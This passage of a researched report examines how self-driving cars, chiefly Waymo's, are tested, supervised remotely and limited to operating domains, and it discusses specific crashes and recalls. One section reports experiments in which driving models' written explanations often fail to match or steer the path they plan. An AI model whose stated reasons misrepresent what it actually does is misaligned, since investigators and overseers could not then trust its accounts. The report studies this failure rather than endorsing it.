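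A crash report from Austin, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, probably describes the same event, although the day in May is redacted in the public version. It says the Waymo stopped, entered the intersection once cross traffic had cleared, and slowed to yield to a car that an officer had directed to go. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph when the two collided. Waymo reported no injuries, but both vehicles had to be towed. The report leaves out the officer's signal to the Waymo and the blocked view, so someone who read only this account would probably blame the crash on a misjudged gap.

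The car recognised an officer, interpreted the gesture correctly and obeyed, which is what most testers would have thought to check. Learner drivers hardly need to be told that an order to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it, but the car didn't act on this.

Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, AutoSpies reports, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, six months after the crash. The simplest repair would be to make the car remember a stop signal until it gets a new one. Even this rule needs exceptions, because the officer might leave without giving a new signal, and the car would then wait at the line until someone released it remotely.

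To find out whether Waymo has fixed more than the one failure, an evaluator could vary the scene. The officer could be hidden from view for two seconds, then for twenty. A construction worker with a stop sign could take the officer's place, or a second officer could wave the car on while the first is hidden. If the car did well on versions its developers had never rehearsed, and not just on the original scene, that would be evidence that it can work out what a signal requires.

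### Scenario libraries

Most testing begins with a library of scenarios, which are set situations used to check how the car behaves. The University of Michigan's behavioural safety assessment shows how much work careful scenario testing takes. In the second part of the study, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues applied their method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system that many researchers use. They warn that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its scores are not direct evidence of how a robotaxi would perform.

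The first test resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. The types of crash these skills are meant to prevent made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

For each skill, the researchers describe the situation with a few numbers. A cut-in needs only two, the gap *d* to the other car and the speed Δ*v* at which the gap is closing. If the other car keeps a constant speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is at least

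b = Δv² / 2d

If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, the car behind needs to brake gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared. If the gap is 3 metres, it needs to brake at more than 4. The researchers compared the required braking with how people had braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They counted a case as high-risk if it required braking as hard as the hardest 1% of those human responses. They discarded trivial and impossible cases, sampled most densely where the risk was high, and ran each case three times. If the car collided in any run, they concluded that it lacked the skill.

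Autoware had 6 of the 14 skills. The table gives some of the results.

| Situation | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Vehicle turns left in front of Autoware | 99 | 56% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
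| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |

The two pedestrian results are the most interesting. The researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the rest of the system the true position of every road user, so a failure to detect the pedestrians can't explain why it hit them. It seems to have handled a crossing pedestrian well only where its programming allowed for one. The software wasn't generally reckless, since it overreacted in about four out of five cut-ins and usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left the crosswalk.

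A failure in a test like this is very informative, but a pass is harder to interpret because the library holds only a few dozen of the endless possible combinations of gap and speed. In the first part of the study, Liu and colleagues assumed that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they defined "similar" more narrowly for riskier cases. They then calculated how many passes would justify 95% confidence in the skill, a result that is only as reliable as the assumption.

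Libraries of ordinary situations are still useful. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of automated cars' crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and argue that testers focus too much on rare cases. But most driving is ordinary, so most crashes would be ordinary even if unusual situations were far more dangerous. If unusual situations made up 1% of the miles and 10% of the crashes, they would be about 11 times as dangerous per mile. An evaluator needs to know their share of both miles and crashes, and nobody has a good count of the miles.

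### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can use a simulator to look for situations that nobody wrote down. The second Michigan test puts the car into a simulated town with signals, roundabouts and other drivers who sometimes make mistakes. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that simulating enough of it to produce them would take an impractical amount of computing. The simulation therefore estimates at each moment which nearby vehicle could most plausibly cause a crash, and raises the chance that this vehicle does something dangerous.

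Counting the resulting crashes directly would make any car look terrible. The researchers correct for this with a method called importance sampling:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of simulated trips, and C(xᵢ) is 1 if trip *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that trip in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the hostile simulation. If a manoeuvre happens on one trip in 100,000 in ordinary traffic and one in 100 in the simulation, each simulated crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

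Liu and colleagues first checked the simulated town with human-like drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan data. They then ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps and estimated that it crashed roughly once every 330 miles, about a thousand times the human rate.

The search also exposed faults that nobody had anticipated. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when another car edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other, so a scripted test with the other car in a slightly different place would have missed it. The fault is evidence against the assumption that the software behaves alike in similar situations. The developers fixed it after hearing about it.

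In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car facing a red light. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already listed in its manual. In roundabouts where it had the right of way, Autoware did not yield to aggressive drivers until they were already in its path, which caused several crashes.

This kind of search is good at finding rare combinations but much weaker on changed rules, because the simulated people misbehave only in the ways their designers allowed. In Michigan's version, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This produces bad merges and drivers who run red lights, but it will never produce a police officer who steps into the road and holds up a hand unless someone thinks to include one.

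The search is also biased towards moments that would be dangerous for a human, because it uses a model of human driving to estimate where crashes are likely. It may therefore focus less on weaknesses that only software would have.

### Track tests

On a closed track, testers can use the real car with its real brakes and sensors. Liu and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3 towards a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. The Tesla ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance release that is now old. Low robotic platforms carried the dummies, so the Tesla could run over them without damage. The testers attached only a positioning device to the car and gave it no information.

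The car passed all ten cases, which is encouraging but proves very little. Even if the testers had drawn the cases at random, a car that failed 26% of the time would pass ten in a row about once in 20 attempts, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The researchers presented the exercise as a demonstration of the method.

They also drove a Lincoln running Autoware on the empty track while a computer filled it with virtual traffic. When a virtual car ran a red light, the Lincoln braked but hit it. Virtual traffic allows many more encounters than dummies do, but in these runs the researchers again bypassed the car's perception system.

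A track is probably the best place to test changed rules, because testers can hire people to play police officers and road workers. Track testing is slow and expensive, so the choice of scenes matters. An independent tester could keep the scenes secret until the day of the test and then retire them to the public library of scenes, since each scene is a fair test of the unfamiliar only once.

These methods can show whether the car's behaviour changes appropriately when the facts change, which is the sense of reasoning that both sides of the dispute need. They do not reveal why the car did what it did. How far the result applies to other scenes remains a guess, though a better one when the tested scenes differ in many ways.

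### Systems that write down their reasons

Some developers want to give the car general knowledge so that it depends less on having met a situation before. Descriptions of traffic police, burning lorries and funeral processions are common in the text used to train language models. A vision-language-action model is designed to apply that knowledge to driving.

The model cuts each camera frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the car's recent movements and route instruction into lists of numbers. A language model processes all of these together and generates text piece by piece, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". The last stage produces the path as a series of points, such as the car's position every half second for the next three seconds.

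The model first draws the written reasoning *c* from p(*c* | *x*), where *x* is the scene, and then draws the path *a* from p(*a* | *x*, *c*). Because the second step depends on *x* as well as *c*, the stage that chooses the path still has the camera data and does not have to use the written reasoning.

Designs differ in how they connect reasoning to the car's path. AutoVLA, a research model, outputs its path in the same sequence as its text, using a vocabulary of small movements. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write one sentence, and then a diffusion model produces the path by starting with a random one and refining it in steps. In ORION, another research model, the planner receives an internal list of numbers instead of the words, so a reader cannot see whatever reasoning reaches it.

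The companies report that reasoning helps. Waymo's researchers found that their experimental model EMMA planned 6.7% better when it wrote out its reasoning first. Nvidia reported in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that its reasoning model planned up to 12% better on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast system for sensor data and a slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, for rare and complicated scenes. In its example, a vehicle is on fire, and a sensible driver would go another way even though the lane may be free.

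Reasoning in writing takes time because the model produces each piece of text after the one before. Nvidia measured a delay of 99 milliseconds in a test car, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. That delay is short enough for ordinary driving, but it only gives the model time to write a short sentence. If a model reasoned for two seconds, the car would travel 27 metres, so long reasoning suits decisions such as whether to turn round, while something faster handles the braking.

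### Does the sentence steer the car?

A car may drive better after training on written reasons without acting on them, because the training might improve the model's internal processing in general, with the written reasons as a by-product. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model acts on its written reasoning. They let the model write its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model produce a path from the altered text and the same camera images.

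Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so the researchers measured how much further each edit moved it than a harmless paraphrase did. The table gives average shifts in metres over 349 recorded driving events, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
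| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Rewrite it with a wrong decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA was more sensitive to whether there was any proper text than to its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, which had extra training by trial and error that the released R1 lacked, responded to meaning. Changing the text to give a wrong decision moved the end of its path about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak because even this edit had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and a two-metre error could matter a great deal.

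The first row shows that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason changed the path no more than rewording it did. Although a wrong reason could misdirect the car on these scenes, the model's own reason apparently gave the path generator almost no information beyond what the cameras provided. The stated reason might contribute more in stranger scenes, where developers want it to help.

A weak link between what the model writes and the path it plans can make driving safer. If the model writes that the left side is clear when the cameras show a truck there, everyone is safer if the path does not depend on that sentence. But the weak link also makes the sentence less useful as an explanation, so an investigator who asked why the car swerved could not rely on it.

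The researchers also checked whether each model's path matched the direction given in its written explanation. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes from one set of recordings. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155, no better than a coin toss. The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo because it uses only the end of the path. Many of Alpamayo's explanations seem to describe a nudge around an obstacle, and a car that moves left and then returns to its lane ends up in roughly the same sideways position as before.

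In a further experiment, researchers erased from the camera images the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so the text does depend on the scene. But the path did not always change with the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its path hardly changed.

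In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models understand cause and effect. They sorted the things in a street scene by their effect on the car. A green light is active if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant, because they don't affect the car yet but would if they stepped into the road. A parked car off to the side is a distractor. The researchers built 7,285 questions from 850 scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red.

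The best of 13 models, a general-purpose one, scored 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four models scored lower than guessing, partly because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. Questions about dormant objects were the hardest, with an average score of 48.5%. This is worrying because much of careful driving near a school is anticipating what a bystander might do.

Training a model to drive seems to reduce this understanding. Alpamayo-1.5 scored almost 34 points below the general model that shares its language backbone, while another driving model lost only about 2 points. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the training rewarded. The loss was greatest where the reward tied the model's reasoning to reproducing recorded paths.

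They also found almost no correlation between how well a model answered the questions and how accurate its ordinary paths were (r = −0.1). This is weak evidence, because with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A clearer example is the model with the most accurate paths, which were off by 0.68 metres on average but which came only seventh on the questions. When the researchers told this model that something in the scene had changed, its error rose to 2.9 metres. However, the target paths in that test were synthetic, since nobody can record what a driver would have done in a scene that never happened.

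These experiments suggest that a car's ability to explain itself is a poor reason to trust it, and that a written explanation can't replace a test of behaviour. The cars may still be able to respond to reasons, since a model might take account of a pedestrian without mentioning one.

### Adding common sense as rules

Another approach is to keep the reasoning separate and write it as logical rules. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses other drivers' behaviour to correct a car's perception. Under one rule, if the software detects no red light but the car ahead has stopped at the signal or a group of vehicles is crossing in front, it infers that the light is red. Under another, if several cars change lanes at the same spot, away from any intersection, it infers that something is blocking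 the lane, even if the cameras have not detected it.

The rules can run all the time or only when the neural network is unsure. To measure that, the network produces a quantity of evidence for each possible answer, and its uncertainty from lack of experience is

u = C / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_C)

where *C* is the number of possible answers and each α is the evidence for one of them. With two answers and a total of 20, the uncertainty is 0.1. With a total of 2.5 it is 0.8, and the rules take over. But a network can also be confidently wrong, and then no warning comes.

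In the CARLA driving simulator, Kimbrell and colleagues found that the rules correctly identified lights and obstacles the network had got wrong. An investigator can read such a rule, and unlike the sentences a vision-language-action model produces, the rule determines the result.

The approach also carries over to new cases, but only to a limited extent. The car doesn't need to know whether the obstacle is a cow or a mattress. But the researchers chose the two situations in advance and wrote rules for them, so the approach handles rare objects well but not changed rules. It also copies other drivers' mistakes. In Austin, where people pass stopped school buses thousands of times a year, a car that treated the surrounding traffic as evidence might conclude that the bus's lights were off.

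### Should generative models be kept out of the car?

In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Missy Cummings called for a moratorium on generative AI in weapons until developers can reliably predict hallucinations, meaning outputs that a model has made up, and have access to real-world test facilities. Cummings wrote that the same reasoning applies to any system whose failure could injure or kill.

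Her argument builds on her ladder of tasks, which runs from skills up to expertise. A component that invents things adds uncertainty on the upper rungs, where the system can least tolerate it. People who think a language model can simply serve as a robot's brain mistake fluent text for judgement. She cites studies in which GPT-4 succeeded at about 12% of planning tasks without substantial human help and at 10.3% of route-planning tasks. In scientific writing, it made things up in 28.6% of cases.

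This is compatible with her refusal elsewhere to demand a pause in self-driving, because she wrote that self-driving cars did not contain generative AI, "at least for now". Waymo's description of its Gemini-trained model suggests that this has changed, and her moratorium would presumably cover that model.

Her planning figures are for GPT-4, which appeared in 2023, so they are a poor guide to the models a developer would put in a car now. But the driving models tested in 2026 also made plenty of errors, so her worry still applies.

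Cummings's further claim that neural networks give a different output every time, even for the same input, is too strong. A trained network with fixed settings gives essentially the same answer to the same image. The variation in chatbots comes mostly from a random choice among likely words, which engineers can switch off. Doing so makes the system easier to test but does not ensure that its answers are right, because two almost identical scenes may still get different answers.

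Her condition for ending the moratorium is the weakest part of her argument. Driverless cars already use vision networks whose individual errors nobody can predict, and she notes that these networks often attach a wrong label with high confidence. Regulators accept such components when errors are rare enough and something else catches them. Some researchers she cites try to detect hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. A car could do the same and slow down when the answers disagree, if it has time.

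A separate safety check could also reject any path that comes too close to another vehicle. But it would protect only against dangers the car can detect. At the intersection in May the way looked clear, so the check might well have let the Waymo proceed.

Developers could instead limit the generative model to telling the car to slow down, stay stopped, turn round or ask for help, and never let it order a move that the rest of the software would reject. A hallucination would then usually just delay the trip. It could still cause a crash, as Cruise's car did in 2022 by stopping in the middle of an intersection, so developers would still have to test where the model stops the car.

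## Setting limits on where it drives, and arranging human help

However well a car does in tests, it will eventually meet something nobody tested. The companies' main answer is to limit how much the car must work out for itself. They keep it on roads where hard cases are rare, program it to stop when it is unsure, and employ people to work out the rest remotely. If this works, a car could be safe without much ability to reason. But between October 2025 and April 2026, every part of this arrangement failed at least once in Waymo's service.

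### Drawing the boundary and enforcing it

In California, a company describes its operating domain to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) when it applies for a permit, and needs the DMV's approval again before enlarging the area. The California Public Utilities Commission then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers, as the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains.

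This division of work can leave gaps. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's latest expansion because stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road. But the DMV had approved the expansion in November, before the power cut. The staff did ask Waymo how it would protect people during major disruptions, and they approved the service in August 2026.

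The car enforces its driving limits mainly through its map. Engineers mark the roads the car may use, and the routing software ignores the rest, so shrinking the domain is quick and easy. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that after the construction-zone incidents of spring 2026, Waymo routed its cars away from freeways while it prepared new software. Weather changes too fast for a map alone, so the company also has to follow forecasts and close roads or call cars back when a storm approaches.

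A car can still end up outside its domain if the routing software makes a mistake or roadworks force it off its planned route. It can detect this by comparing its position with the map. A flood or a power cut on an approved street is much harder to detect, because the car is still somewhere the map allows. The software then has to recognise from its sensors that it can no longer handle the street, which takes some of the judgement that the limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

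### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road near San Antonio, Texas. The system detected water that might be impassable and slowed down but kept driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and the flood swept the car away.

The filing describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, and leaves the space for the cause blank. One possible explanation is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *L* the harm of driving into deep water, and *S* the expected harm of stopping. The car should stop when

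p > S / L

If *L* is 1,000 and *S* is 20, the planner should stop the car once *p* exceeds 2%. If faster traffic behind raises *S* to 100, the same planner won't stop until *p* exceeds 10%. Slowing down gives the car a better look at the water, but that only helps if the car will stop when the water still looks too deep.

On the day of the incident, Waymo first narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and conditions with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

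Limiting where the car drives was quick and sensible, but it works only for floods that someone can predict. If a water main burst on a sunny day, the car would still have to decide whether to drive through the water. The car can also stop when it doesn't need to. In early May, a Waymo blocked traffic on a main street in Austin, apparently because there was water on the road. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. A person can judge the water's depth by how far it comes up the wheels of the cars ahead. Unless the car can make a similar inference, it will either drive into some floods or block the road at some puddles.

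### Where the car stops

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo was testing its software on freeways, but this car was not cleared to use them. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), drawing on Waymo's crash report, describes how four vehicles got past safely over the next two minutes and 18 seconds. Then a Honda SUV tried to drive around the Waymo and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck's driver lost control, and the truck broke through the railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people inside reported back pain but chose not to go to hospital.

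A human driver who had taken the wrong ramp would have carried on to the next exit. The car was not allowed to drive there, so it stopped in a live lane. Driving a mile or so outside its domain would probably have been safer, particularly as other Waymo cars were already using freeways. Engineers could let a car that has strayed continue to the nearest safe place to leave the road.

The longer a car blocks a lane, the more drivers have to get around it. Suppose ten vehicles pass each minute and each has a 1 in 500 chance of crashing because of the stopped car. The chance of at least one crash is about 4% after two minutes and 59% after 45 minutes. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami reported that construction had brought a Waymo to the edge of its service area, where it braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck took it away.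 No one crashed, but several drivers had to swerve.

Staying still can also hurt someone who is already in contact with the car. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the vehicle. His foot was not broken. Cruise's remedy after the dragging in San Francisco was to keep the car where it was, which would have been wrong in Scottsdale. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that the cars' own mistakes almost always came from being too cautious, such as stopping in a bad place.

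The standards are loose enough to allow bad stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum level of safety. He says a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, is arguably a Level 3 system. The label matters because a Level 3 system relies on a person to take over, and a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel.

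### What a remote helper does

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. His office published the replies, including letters from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries.

A Waymo car sends a request for help when its software meets an ambiguous scene, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Helpers do not watch the cars for problems. A dispatch system passes each request to a free helper trained for that kind of question. A simple request might involve checking whether the car is empty or clean, and a harder one might involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. Zoox says its helpers can see and hear what the car detects, and can see what it plans to do.

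The helper usually answers within seconds and is then free to help another car. The software remains in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the problem before the answer arrives. It can also reject or delay a suggested path. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that waited because a cyclist was about to cross the path a helper had proposed. Helpers don't prevent collisions, because the car would have to brake or swerve long before they could reply. If the connection fails, the car should find somewhere to pull over.

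Companies differ in how much they let a helper do. The table combines information from their letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, excluding a person's response time.

| Company | What a helper may do | Where helpers work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; move a stopped car onto a shoulder at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
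| Tesla | Advise, change the path and nudge the car; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | United States | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |

Waymo said in February that nobody had yet used its 2 mph tool outside training. The tool would not have helped on US 101, where there was no shoulder to move onto.

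Markey's office regards these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That concern applies more to remote driving, Tesla's last resort, than to remote advice. When a stopped car needs a helper to check whether a road is closed, another quarter of a second makes little difference. The table doesn't include the wait for a free helper, which can be far longer.

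All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often helpers intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and emergency services. For example, the NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, a helper in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

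### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

The NTSB found that the Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. Another vehicle passed the bus before a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. One more driver followed it, and nobody crashed.

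The car's first decision was correct, and so was its decision to check. Markey's office thinks the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, and refuse to drive into a cyclist. But the case shows that when a car asks a question because it can't interpret the scene, it has much less to check the answer against.

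Two other explanations the office considered, that the helper lacked an American driving licence or had received outdated video, are unlikely. The helper was in Michigan, where Waymo's American staff work. The stop arms were still out when the car set off, so a video delay of a fraction of a second would not have hidden them. Replacing the helper with a driver at the scene would not have guaranteed a better result, since five human drivers passed the same bus.

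A better remedy would take account of what each possible answer allows the car to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that helpers answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04.

That is still a 4% chance of driving past a bus while children may be crossing, to save perhaps half a minute. If a second helper, answering independently, also said "No", the chance would fall to about 0.04%. A wrong "Yes" would only delay the car, so the company could require a second opinion only for answers that release it.

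### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but Waymo's cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests than usual for confirmation that it was safe to cross. Human helpers took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

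Waymo (2026) gave this account to the California Public Utilities Commission in January, after first claiming that the number of stops was confidential. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

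City officials described consequences that Waymo's account left out. According to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency workers. SFCTA and KQED both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this seems to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area, an average of almost two stops each.

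At first, some experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. Waymo's account instead points to a queue, which Smith had suggested as one possibility. Some simple arithmetic shows how a queue can appear suddenly. Let *N* be the number of cars in the blackout, *Z* the average number of minutes a car drives between requests, and *X* the number of requests that helpers can answer per minute. If *W* is the average time from request to answer, each car sends one request every *Z* + *W* minutes. Once every helper is busy, the cars can't get more than *X* answers a minute between them, so

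W = N / X − Z

Suppose 50 helpers are available and each takes half a minute per request, so *X* is 100, and *Z* is five minutes. With 200 cars there is no queue and an answer takes half a minute, but with 800 cars it takes three minutes, and with 1,600 it takes 11. This steep growth would explain why the confirmation procedure worked in smaller outages. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the procedure out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting it to its current scale.

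The formula also supports Waymo's fix. If 800 cars each sent a request every ten minutes instead of every five, no queue would form. Waymo's staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an alert. These changes should help in another power cut, but they may help less in an earthquake, when the cars would send different requests.

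Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the company let requests for help exceed what its human helpers could handle. But the software determined where the cars waited. A driver who is unsure about a dark signal can pull over before reaching it, and a car that did the same would have been less of an obstacle to a fire engine.

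### Does the car drive itself?

In an essay from August 2023, Marcus argued that the self-driving cars on public roads were not yet truly self-driving, because each had either a safety driver or a person who could help it remotely. Ten cars had just stalled on a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. He was writing on a Boeing 747, and said he liked its autopilot because the plane also had a human crew.

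The word "nanny" exaggerates the supervision that Waymo describes. One person can't watch 43 cars, and most requests are resolved without human help. But Marcus was right that the cars depend on people, and the blackout showed how much can go wrong when those people are too busy to answer. The comparison with the 747 is also less reassuring than it might seem, because a 747's pilot is on board and can take the controls at once.

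People who judge a driver by its record can reply that the car and its helpers should count as one system. A pedestrian wants to avoid being hit and has little reason to care whether the software or a person in Michigan made the right decision. The crash record already reflects the helpers' work, including their mistakes. This is a good reply, but it means that a company's permission to operate should also depend on its helpers. If the company halved the number of helpers or doubled the kinds of question they handle, it would be changing the driver, and its earlier record would be weaker evidence.

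The record also comes mostly from days when help was available. Aurora sets a useful standard for days when it isn't. If a helper doesn't respond, for whatever reason, the truck should remain just as safe and carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. An evaluator could test any company's car against this standard by cutting its connection at many points along a route and noting where it ends up. A car that stops in an intersection should fail, even if it never hits anything.

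Companies that employ helpers have, in effect, accepted that some situations need human judgement. They disagree with Marcus about whether that judgement has to be in the car. A helper can make decisions that aren't urgent, such as whether there is a way round a closed road. The car still has to make any decision needed within a second or two and choose a safe place to wait.

### More cars, more requests

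On an ordinary day, the arrangement should scale well. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in February, so each ride had less than two minutes of helper time, whereas a taxi driver is needed for the whole journey. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, the figure Rivers took from the recall filings, and at the February ratio it would need about 105 helpers. Waymo says that requests per mile have been falling, so it may need fewer. A large pool of helpers also handles random changes in demand better, because a busy hour in Phoenix may be a quiet one in Miami.

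Expansion could raise the rate again. Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Helpers will also have to learn the rules and customs of each new place.

Help is harder to provide when hundreds of cars need it for the same reason, because the requests arrive together and a large pool of helpers offers less protection. Some of the help also has to be local. During the blackout, people retrieved at least 63 cars, or about 8% of those in the area. If a similar power cut caught the 1,200 cars that Waymo had in San Francisco by the autumn of 2026, crews would have to reach about 90 cars through jammed streets at the same rate of retrieval.

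An operating domain doesn't usually limit how many cars a company may run in one city. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, suggested in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that California should cap self-driving cars at 5% of ride-hailing vehicles. A fixed percentage has little to do with safety, since 5% could be too high or too low depending on how many helpers a company has. A better limit would depend on how many requests for help the company can answer, and how many cars it can retrieve, at the worst time.

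Missy Cummings told Carrier Management (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure there is a backup for catastrophic failures. At a hearing in San Francisco in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but declined to give the ratio of helpers to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without that information, a city can't work out how long the cars would wait for help in its next emergency. It could instead ask Waymo to run a drill in which several hundred parked cars send requests for help within the same few minutes, while the fire department calls the hotline and times how long someone takes to answer.

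## Comparing its crashes with those of human drivers

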